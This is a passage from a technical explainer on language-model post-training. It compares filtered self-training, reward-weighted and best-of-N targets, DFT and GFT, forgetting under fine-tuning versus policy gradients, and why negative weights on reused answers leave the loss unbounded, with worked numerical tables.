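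where p is now the solve rate of the model being trained. The right-hand side is minus the forward KL. The two sides are equal when q is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Filtering therefore makes the bound exact, and fine-tuning on the filtered answers raises it. If both steps were perfect, the average log solve rate over the training prompts could never fall.

In real training runs, the steps are imperfect and improvement isn't guaranteed beyond the training prompts. Singh and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming, and found that fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers improved performance more than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The gains diminished after a couple of rounds, which they attributed to possible overfitting on a few thousand problems. Restarting from the base model each round worked about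 as well on the trained task as continuing from the previous round's model, and transferred much better to other tasks.

Singh and colleagues' loss gives every correct answer a weight of 1, so a problem with 30 correct samples counts thirty times as much as a problem with one. Normalising the weights within each prompt makes the two problems count equally. This changes the expected gradient at the start of training from ∇p to ∇p/p = ∇log p, which gives hard prompts the emphasis that MaxRL is designed to give them.

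Developers still use the filter. In *Nautile-370M*, Chenebaux (2026) fine-tuned a 371-million-parameter model on its own verified correct answers as one stage of training. This stage and another, which used a modified form of GRPO, together raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 28.0 to 33.4 per cent, but that figure does not separate their contributions.

### Exponentiated rewards and best-of-N

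A filter needs a clear line between right and wrong. For graded returns, a common choice is to multiply the model's probability by an exponential of the return:

q(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Each answer sampled from π_old then has a weight proportional to exp(R/β). This is the target of reward-weighted regression, a method that Peters and Schaal published in 2007 for controlling robots. The temperature β sets how selective the weights are. For the batch with returns 1, 0, 0 and 0:

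| β | Weight of the correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

As β decreases, the method moves from plain imitation of the sampled answers towards the filter. Subtracting a baseline b from every return doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(−b/β), and normalisation removes that factor.

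*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) puts the advantage in the exponent and fits the resulting target by supervised regression. Robotics researchers still use the method. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prize-winning system for folding garments, applies the weights when sampling video frames instead of in the loss, so frames with low weights are almost never loaded. The expected update is the same, but the computer avoids decoding frames that would barely affect it.

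The target can be defined without a model. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, used q(y) ∝ exp(r(y, y*)/τ), where y* is a reference output and the reward r is minus the number of edits needed to turn y into y*. They could sample from this target directly by randomly editing the reference, so they needed no importance weights or answers from the model.

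The best temperatures were surprisingly high. In recognising individual speech sounds, the error rate fell from 22.2 per cent with ordinary maximum-likelihood training to 19.9 per cent at τ = 0.9. At that temperature, a reference of 20 sounds usually receives between five and nine edits, so training almost never used the correct output. In English-to-French translation, the gain was 0.4 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Positive weights on imperfect outputs can evidently help, at least when the weights shrink with distance from a known correct output. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) noted, however, that no rigorous result showed why the fitted distribution should make better predictions.

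Best-of-N selection avoids choosing a temperature. The model writes N answers, and training uses only the one with the highest return. Singh and colleagues describe RAFT, an earlier method, as the version of their framework that does this for each prompt. The selection also implies a target. If F(r) is the probability that an answer's return is at most r, the best of N independent answers has a return of at most r with probability F(r)^N. For example, if a model is right a quarter of the time, the best of four answers is right with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68.

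Only the ranking of the returns matters, so returns of 1 and 100 have the same effect if they rank the same. Selection can make an answer at most N times as probable as before, because the answer has only N chances to appear in the batch. Exponential weights have no such built-in limit. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) cites several papers that train a model to match the best-of-N distribution, so that it has to write only one answer when in use.

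### One target, two routes

The exponential form is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose we want a high average return but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point π₀. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Since R(y) = β log exp(R(y)/β), the return can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

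The expression π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) is not yet a distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum Z gives the reward-tilted distribution q*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖q*) + β log Z

The last term does not depend on π, so the unique best policy is q*, where the divergence is zero. If the starting model is right 25 per cent of the time, q* is right 48 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 0.25, as in the table of exponential weights. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, q* is the power distribution, which needs no correctness labels.

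Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty thus approaches q* through reverse KL, while weighted fine-tuning on answers from π₀ approaches it through forward KL. If the model can represent q* exactly, both objectives have the same optimum, and the practical differences are in how training reaches it. Norouzi and colleagues stress that forward KL uses samples from a fixed distribution, whereas the policy gradient uses samples from a model that changes during training. When rewards are rare, a poor model may produce no rewarded answers to reinforce.

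That advantage is largest for targets that can be sampled directly, like theirs. When the answers come from π₀ and the weights from returns, forward KL has the same difficulty. If no sampled answer succeeds, the weights are equal and contain no information about how to succeed.

### A target over the sampled answers only

The update Σ Wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ) reaches zero at the target only on average over many batches. On one fixed batch, it continues to raise the sampled answers at the expense of all others. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, proposes a version that stops on the batch itself. It considers only the relative probabilities of the sampled answers:

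pᵢ = π(yᵢ) / (π(y₁) + … + π(y_N))

Its target multiplies the old relative probabilities by exponentials of the standardised returns and rescales the result to sum to one. This is the reward-tilted optimum restricted to the batch. In the batch of four, if the old relative probabilities are all 0.25, the standardised returns of +1.73 and −0.58 give a target of 0.77 for the correct answer and 0.08 for each wrong one. Each answer's log-probability is weighted by its target minus pᵢ. These weights start at +0.52 for the correct answer and −0.17 for each wrong one, and shrink to zero as the model approaches the target, so several training steps on one batch cannot move the model indefinitely far.

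The target is positive everywhere, but the weights are signed, so Kaddour's results support having a finite end point rather than avoiding negative weights. In a toy task, a small network had to produce ten-symbol sequences and received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. The method finished with an error rate of 7.4 per cent. The error rate was above 99 per cent for a version that used the same standardised returns as plain policy-gradient weights, and for one that left the old probabilities out of the target.

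The results on language models are narrower, as Kaddour tested only two models on three tasks. With Qwen3-1.7B, the new method and GRPO reached similar accuracy on grade-school mathematics. On graph-colouring puzzles, GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps, while the new method scored about 0.96. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods learned the puzzles, with scores of about 0.96 and 0.81.

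### Why the position of a weight matters

A teacher can often supply a whole distribution over the next token at every position of an answer. Training can then minimise a KL divergence at each position instead of raising the probability of the sampled token. Multiplying an answer's divergences by its weight W makes better answers count for more, but Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues show that this does not bring the model any closer to the distribution that the weights describe.

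Suppose answers 1 and 2 share an opening and then diverge: answer 1 continues with token A and answer 2 with token B. Their weights are 0.53 and 0.20. After that opening, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The weighted divergence at this position is

0.53 · KL(teacher‖π) + 0.20 · KL(teacher‖π) = 0.73 · KL(teacher‖π)

Its minimum is at 0.6 and 0.4 for any positive weights, because both answers have the same target at this position. The weights only affect how strongly the position counts.

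The weighted log-likelihood at the same position is 0.53 log π(A) + 0.20 log π(B). It is highest when π(A) = 0.53/0.73 ≈ 0.73 and π(B) ≈ 0.27. The ratio of the weights now sets the probabilities. Each weight reflects a complete answer, so information about what comes later can influence the choice of this token. Per-token divergences to the teacher leave that information out.

A real network shares its parameters between positions and cannot match every target perfectly, so weights outside a divergence still influence which positions it fits best. A weight on a log-likelihood changes the end point only where the data contain different continuations of the same context. Xie and colleagues show that giving a single demonstrated token a weight of 0.3 is equivalent, for one step, to using a target made of 30 per cent that token and 70 per cent the current model's distribution. This target changes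 with the model, so if no other token ever appears in that position, training still ends at the one-hot distribution but takes longer to get there.

### When one answer takes all the weight

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If these vary independently from token to token, the standard deviation of the sum, σ, grows with the square root of the answer's length. Exponentiating the log-ratios turns moderate differences between answers into extreme ones. If the answers' log-ratios are normally distributed, ESS/N approaches exp(−σ²) in large batches. A standard deviation of only 0.1 per token gives σ = 1 after 100 tokens, and an ESS of 37 per cent of N. After 400 tokens, σ is 2 and the ESS is below 2 per cent of N.

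Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a target that raises a teacher's probability of each answer to the fourth power. A token's log-ratio is then four times the teacher's log-probability minus the log-probability under the model that wrote it. When the two models agree, this equals three times the token's log-probability, so it still varies with the token drawn. Its standard deviation was about 4.6 per token, or 4.6 × √64 ≈ 37 over a block of 64 tokens. That is far too much variation for 16 answers, whose weights remain useful only if their log-ratios differ by no more than about log 16 ≈ 2.8.

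One answer received all the weight from the first block onwards, and ESS/N stayed at its minimum of 1/16. The update therefore amounted to fine-tuning on one answer chosen more or less at random. The weights were still positive and summed to one, and nothing in the training log looked unusual. Drawing answers from the trained model at a temperature of one quarter fixed this. This temperature raises the model's token probabilities to the fourth power as well, so the random remainder cancels, and ESS/N stayed between 0.39 and 0.64 during training.

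Returns can cause the same problem. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 in the batch of four reduced the ESS from 3.1 to 1.1. Standardising the returns avoids having to tune β to their scale, but Kaddour warns that it magnifies trivial differences. If one answer in a group of 16 scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, that answer gets a standardised return of 3.87 and the others each get −0.26. If the old probabilities are equal, that answer then gets 81 per cent of the target.

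Another safeguard is to check the weights while the answers are still being written. When the ESS falls below half of N, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues discard partial answers with low weights, copy those with high weights and make the weights equal again. Each copy keeps the training weights already recorded for its earlier tokens, so the opening tokens come to dominate the loss unless the method rescales these training weights after every round of copying.

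Their weights also fell with every token, so an answer that ended early kept a high weight while the others' weights kept falling. In a test where all the weights should have been equal, the weighted average length was 25.9 tokens below the unweighted average. Training with these weights would have taught the model to stop reasoning early. Lowering each finished answer's weight by the average drop among the unfinished ones reduced the gap to 0.13 tokens.

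## How far supervised fine-tuning and policy gradients are the same update

Importance sampling can turn an average over a target's answers into an average over the model's own, so we can write ordinary supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient. Two research teams did this and concluded that fine-tuning is less stable than policy-gradient training.

### The inverse-probability identity

Let y* be the demonstration for a prompt. Fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y*). Now suppose we sample answers from the model instead, give a reward of 1 for reproducing y* exactly and 0 for anything else, and divide by the answer's probability:

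E[ (1[y = y*] / π(y)) ∇log π(y) ] = π(y*) · (1/π(y*)) · ∇log π(y*) = ∇log π(y*)

The indicator 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the sampled answer is the demonstration and 0 otherwise, so only the demonstration's term in the average is nonzero. Fine-tuning on a demonstration is therefore a policy gradient with an exact-match reward and an extra factor of 1/π(y).

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute fine-tuning's tendency to generalise less well than reinforcement learning to this factor. They argue that the factor becomes very large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, making the gradients too large and training unstable. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), is meant to cancel the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability of that token, which is treated as a constant when the gradient is computed.

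DFT changes one line of code, and the gains were large. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and measured their average accuracy, in per cent, on five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
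| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

The improvement held up in repeated runs. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues ran the comparison three times on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training a small adapter instead of the whole network. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 15.4 per cent and DFT 32.3 per cent.

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity and calls the problem "gradient explosion". Its method, Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), multiplies a token's loss by its probability only when that probability is below a threshold. It also replaces the single demonstration with a group of eight answers: the demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained. The answers get advantages as in GRPO, so those with below-average rewards have negative weights.

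Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 46.5 per cent on the MATH benchmark before training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 60.7 per cent, DFT to 64.4, GRPO to 66.0 and GFT to 70.5. But with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, GFT scored 44.8 per cent on the same benchmark, below ordinary fine-tuning's 46.5 per cent.

### Why the factor does no harm

The inverse probability would make the gradient estimate noisy if it came from sampling the model. If the demonstration has probability 0.01, about 99 of every 100 samples contribute nothing and the remaining one gets a weight of 100. The variance of an estimate from one sample is then 99 times the squared length of the demonstration's gradient. But fine-tuning doesn't need to sample, because it already has the demonstration. It computes the average exactly, and the factor of 100 cancels against the probability of 0.01. Li, He and colleagues make the same point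 in their analysis of the identity.

The loss updates the network through its gradient with respect to the logits. For a demonstrated token with probability p, the gradient's component on that token is proportional in size to 1 − p, which is at most 1. The full gradient vector at one position has length at most √2.

| Probability p of the demonstrated token | Factor 1/p | Push in fine-tuning, 1 − p | Push in DFT, p(1 − p) |
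|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

As p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the factor 1/p grows a hundredfold, but the push in fine-tuning grows by only 11 per cent. The gradient in the parameters can still be large, because the gradient for an answer is a sum over many tokens and the network may be very sensitive to some parameters. But the loss itself contributes nothing that grows like 1/p.

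The identity also shows that the sign of a weight means little unless we know where the answers came from. If we subtract a baseline of 1 from the weights in the on-policy version, a demonstration with probability 0.01 has weight +99 and every other answer has weight −1, but the average gradient doesn't change. So ordinary fine-tuning can be written with positive weights on demonstrations or with signed weights on the model's own answers. Its stability depends on the gradient the training program computes from the answers it actually has.

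An experiment by Gan and colleagues seems to support their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning with only positive weights is unstable. When they removed the threshold rule from GFT, training became very volatile. But that version kept the group advantages, so it also pushed down the worse answers, and pushing down unlikely tokens can destabilise training by itself.

### What the remedies change

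Since p ∇log p = ∇p, DFT maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas fine-tuning maximises the sum of their logarithms. At a single position, ∇p is the exact policy gradient when choosing the demonstrated token earns a reward of 1. DFT therefore replaces fine-tuning's objective with a reinforcement learning objective, rather than repairing a faulty estimate of fine-tuning's gradient. Like reinforcement learning, it learns slowly from tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

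DFT also changes the end point of training. Suppose that after the same opening text, 70 per cent of the demonstrations continue with token A and 30 per cent with token B. Fine-tuning reaches its optimum when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. DFT maximises 0.7p_A + 0.3p_B, which is largest when the model always chooses A.

Whether this helps depends on how much the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared the ordinary loss with one that maximises p directly, on three kinds of task:

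- **Mathematics:** Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the training solutions an average probability of 0.81. Maximising p led to an average accuracy of 36.5 per cent, against 22.7 for the ordinary loss.
- **Medical reasoning:** The average probability was about 0.5, and the two losses performed about equally.
- **Puzzles with letters drawn in text characters:** The average probability was about 0.01, and the ordinary loss was clearly better.

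If the factor 1/p made gradients explode, cancelling it should have helped most on the puzzles, where 1/p is largest. But cancelling it made the results there worse, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

On the mathematics problems, Li, Qiu and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary loss but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 38.2 per cent, slightly more than maximising p did. Most of the gain therefore seems to come simply from not imitating tokens to which a capable model gives a low probability. Many of these tokens may be mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording.

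Results on programming are mixed. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that maximising p was preferable in programming, as in mathematics. But Li, He and colleagues found that, with Qwen3-4B-Base, DFT averaged 40.0 per cent on three programming benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged 45.7 per cent.

DFT's weakness is that it barely changes the model when the model gives the demonstrated token a low probability p, whether the demonstration is wrong or contains knowledge the model lacks. In the target view of Xie and colleagues, if p is 0.1, DFT's target for one step is 10 per cent the demonstrated token and 90 per cent the model's current distribution, so the token's target probability is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

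Their own method distributes the remaining 0.9 according to a mixture of the model's and a teacher's probabilities. If the mixture uses only the teacher, and the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.8, the target becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. They report better results than the other methods they tested in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Unlike DFT, their method needs a teacher whose token probabilities are available.

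A comparison with policy gradients can also lead to the opposite emphasis, on questions the model cannot yet solve. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) have the model answer each training question twice and multiply the demonstration's loss by the share of wrong answers, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0.

On average, this weight equals the advantage of a correct answer, which is 1 minus the solve rate. A policy gradient also depends on how often the model finds a correct answer. Wen and colleagues drop that dependence because a demonstration is always available. They call the result a substitute for the policy gradient and "not an algebraic identity".

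With Qwen3-1.7B, the new method scored 57.4 per cent on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.2, below the model's 56.4 before this training. GRPO scored 59.4, but it generated eight answers per question, while the new method generated two. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the new method and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 24.2 per cent on MATH-500, and GRPO scored 36.2.

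None of these weights on demonstrations is negative. Li, He and colleagues add a stage after ordinary fine-tuning to reverse some of what it teaches. They freeze the parameter changes from fine-tuning and learn multipliers for them, which can be negative. They train the multipliers to maximize the model's confidence, without checking whether its answers are correct.

This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score to 37.8 per cent over three runs, compared with 32.3 for DFT. In one trained model, replacing the negative multipliers with zero cut the score from 37.1 to 20.1 per cent. But in one programming experiment the same change raised the score from 49.8 to 52.6, so reversing what the model learned in fine-tuning does not always help.

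### Who wrote the answers: experiments on forgetting

This reweighting doesn't change the source of the text. In the token-level identity, the model chooses the next token, but the preceding text still comes from the demonstration. To measure how much the source matters, we have to keep the weighting fixed and change where the answers come from.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting. They first trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They ran dozens of training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between new and old abilities. GRPO, without a KL penalty, left the old abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only by losing some of the old abilities.

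They then used the chemistry questions to separate the source of the answers from the signs of the weights:

| Source of the answers | Only positive weights | Positive and negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from outside | Fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| The current model | REINFORCE with returns of 1 and 0: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

SimPO, like DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like fine-tuning. So in this test, forgetting depended on the source of the answers, not on whether any weights were negative.

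Chen and colleagues added REINFORCE to their comparison of fine-tuning and GRPO. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Trained task | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
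| Countdown puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |

REINFORCE had no baseline here, so none of its weights were negative. It retained old abilities about as well as GRPO on two of the three tasks, but it learned less, especially on the puzzles. Advantages therefore seem to affect learning more than forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model. They found that forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in language models.

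The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The team could therefore calculate which correct labels required the smallest change to the model. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a second test, fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So fixed answers with positive weights can preserve old abilities if they stay close to what the model already does.

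A model's own correct answers are close to it in KL divergence. The bound behind Singh and colleagues' filtering method implies that no other distribution over correct answers has a smaller KL divergence from the model. This divergence is minus the log of the solve rate, or about 1.4 for a solve rate of a quarter. A target made up of one outside answer is much further away. If the answer has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the divergence is −500 log 0.9 ≈ 53.

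Distance is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than the fine-tuned one even though it had moved further in KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment in which fine-tuning and a method that trains on the model's own answers shifted the model by almost exactly the same amount, but their retention scores were 0.83 and 0.95 respectively.

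One possible reason is that a small share of tokens causes most of the forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that outside demonstrations contain many tokens to which the model gives low probability while giving high probability to another token. The model's own answers rarely contain such tokens. The fine-tuning update on these tokens is also near its maximum size, since 1 − p is close to 1. Leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested.

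### Is the forgetting just bad tuning?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the conclusion that fine-tuning needs the model's own answers to avoid forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons used learning rates that were too high. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 points on old ones. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With different settings, fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

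Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but in their runs it reduced the gain on the new task. The smaller batches may explain the difference, because the model takes more steps per pass through the data. Joshi and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the claim that outside demonstrations always cause severe forgetting.

It does not fully remove the advantage of training on the model's own answers. Joshi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a method that trains the model on its own answers, with a copy of the model that has seen the demonstration as the teacher. The two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On US bar exam questions, the best gain with at most 3 points of forgetting was 7.3 points for fine-tuning and 18.5 for the other method. The other method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although both caused severe forgetting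 at high ones.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model can lose the ability to solve some of its training problems while it learns to solve others. In mathematics, these losses limited the improvement in pass@1 and reduced pass@32.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well the demonstrations suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-32B to fine-tune two smaller models. Gemma-3-12B forgot across a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen model also beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies the same idea by rewriting outside data to be closer to the model's own output, without changing the fine-tuning loss.

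### When the two updates coincide

A small example gives the exact conditions. Take one prompt with three possible answers, two of them correct, and a model with a separate logit for each. Its solve rate is 0.25. The last three columns show the average change to each logit, for a step size of 1:

| Answer | Probability | Policy gradient | Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | Fine-tuning on an outside demonstration of B |
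|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.20 | +0.15 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| B, correct | 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.95 |
| C, wrong | 0.75 | −0.19 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The policy gradient and the gradient from fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers point in the same direction. The fine-tuning gradient is four times as long because rescaling the correct answers' probabilities to sum to one divides by the solve rate. Without that rescaling, the two gradients are identical. The gradient from the outside demonstration points in a different direction and lowers the probability of A, a correct answer the model already gives, because the target contains only B.

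More generally, with returns of 1 and 0, the two updates have the same direction if the target multiplies the current probability of every correct answer by one factor above 1 and that of every wrong answer by another below 1. This condition fails if a demonstration gives one correct answer a larger factor than another.

The two updates also match for only one step unless the model generates new answers. If the filtered answers stay fixed, fine-tuning ends with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the same ratio as at the start. The policy gradient keeps reinforcing A more than B because the model produces A more often. With small steps along the average gradient, A has a probability of about 0.97 and B about 0.02 when the solve rate reaches 99 per cent.

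Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients end at the correct distribution closest to the starting model, which here would be 0.8 and 0.2. But their proof treats training as alternating between filtering the answers and fitting the result exactly, and ordinary gradient steps on the logits do not do that.

On a single prompt, fine-tuning on the model's correct answers follows the same path as the policy gradient if the model writes new answers after every step. Across many prompts, the rescaling gives hard prompts more weight, so the paths differ unless every correct answer counts equally.

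Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average update when the current model generates the answers, but with a fixed set of answers it can make training repeatedly lower the probability of the same wrong ones.

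## Why negative weights can make training diverge

If training keeps reusing a wrong answer with a negative weight, it keeps lowering that answer's probability, however small it already is. The loss on a fixed batch of answers shows why positive weights behave differently.

### Positive weights give the loss a floor

Take N different answers to one prompt, with normalised weights W₁ … W_N. The weighted update reduces the loss

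L = −Σ Wᵢ log π(yᵢ)

No probability exceeds one, so no term is negative and the loss cannot fall below zero. This loss is a cross-entropy, and splitting it in two gives its exact minimum:

L = −Σ Wᵢ log Wᵢ + Σ Wᵢ log [ Wᵢ / π(yᵢ) ]

The first sum is the entropy of the weights, which training cannot change. The second sum is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for any positive u, so its negative, Σ Wᵢ log [π(yᵢ)/Wᵢ], is at most Σ π(yᵢ) − Σ Wᵢ, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The second sum is zero when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its weight. For the teacher's weights in the batch of four (0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07), the lowest possible loss is 1.16.

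If one answer has a negative weight, −v, the loss has no minimum. The loss then contains the term v log ε, where ε is the probability of that answer. As ε shrinks to zero and the other answers share the remaining probability in fixed proportions, this term goes to minus infinity while all the other terms stay finite.

The GRPO advantages for the same batch were +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Suppose all four answers start with a probability of 0.25. Raising the correct answer's probability to 1 lowers its term in the loss by 1.73 × log 4 ≈ 2.4, and that term can't fall any further. Each tenfold drop in one wrong answer's probability lowers that answer's term by 0.58 × log 10 ≈ 1.3, so two such drops reduce the loss by more than 2.4. The wrong answer's probability can keep shrinking toward zero, so the loss has no lower bound.

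A loss without a minimum can ruin a language model because the model computes all its answers from the same parameters. Driving one answer's logit towards minus infinity therefore also changes answers that nobody meant to penalise. If each answer's logit were a separate parameter, training would only make the wrong answers less and less likely.

### What a baseline does to reused answers

Le Roux and colleagues worked out what "naive" REINFORCE optimises when its answers come from a fixed distribution μ. Naive here means that the weight is the return minus a baseline c, with no importance ratio to correct for the age of the answers. Apart from a constant, the loss is

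R⁺ · KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻‖π) − c · KL(μ‖π)

Here μ⁺ is a distribution over only the answers with positive returns, each weighted in proportion to its probability times its return. The distribution μ⁻ is defined the same way for negative returns, using their absolute values. R⁺ and R⁻ are the average sizes of the positive and negative returns under μ, with all other answers counted as zero. The derivation regroups the loss into a combination of sums of the form −Σ q log π, each of which equals KL(q‖π) plus a constant.

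The first term pulls the model towards the good answers, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. A KL divergence is never negative but can be arbitrarily large, so the first term has a lower bound and the second, which subtracts a KL divergence, does not. The third term comes from the baseline. A positive baseline pushes the model away from every answer in the data, including the good ones, and a negative baseline pulls it towards all of them.

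When the model equals μ, KL(μ‖π) is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so the baseline doesn't affect the average update. That stops being true after the first step on the same answers. With returns of 1 and 0 and a solve rate of 0.25, four baselines that are equivalent on-policy have very different effects on a fixed set:

| Baseline | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Effect on a fixed set of answers |
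|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | Imitates all answers, correct ones twice as strongly |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Fine-tunes on the correct answers |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Loss has no minimum |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | Loss has no minimum, and nothing raises the correct answers directly |

The loss is guaranteed to have a lower bound only if the baseline is no higher than the lowest return. Le Roux and colleagues point out, however, that the model then no longer learns what to avoid from wrong answers.

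It may not be necessary to avoid all negative weights. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues prove in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that training on another model's answers still improves the policy if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. Under that condition, the policy doesn't get worse even if some weights are negative and the loss has no minimum.

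The sum of the weights helps explain this threshold. Suppose again that every answer has its own logit. An answer outside the batch has no weight, but its logit still changes by −ηπ(y) times the sum of the batch's weights, where η is the step size. A positive sum therefore lowers the logits of answers outside the batch, and a negative sum raises them, even for answers that make no sense. On average, the sum is positive when the baseline is below the mean return and negative when the baseline is above it.

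Even below the threshold, negative weights on a fixed set can cost variety. Take the earlier example with two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C, which make up 20, 5 and 75 per cent of the data. Training to the end with separate logits gives:

| Baseline | Final probability of A | Final probability of B | Final probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |
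| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.12 to 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer disappears with every baseline, including zero. A higher baseline only removes B, the less common correct answer.

### Why fresh samples avoid the runaway

On-policy REINFORCE raises the average return, which cannot exceed 1 when the returns are 1 and 0. Once a wrong answer is very improbable, making it even less probable barely raises the average. Sampling imposes the same limit because, as Le Roux and colleagues observe, an answer with a low probability is unlikely to turn up in the data. When it does appear, its update is still full-sized, but it appears less and less often as its probability falls.

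The table compares two ways of training a model that chooses between one right and one wrong answer. Both answers start at a probability of 0.5, the wrong answer has weight −1, the right one has weight 0, and the step size is 0.1. In the second column, training reuses the wrong answer at every step. In the third, each step applies the average update for a new answer written by the current model.

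| Steps | Probability of the wrong answer, reused | Probability of the wrong answer, sampled afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.000000006 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁸⁶ | 0.005 |

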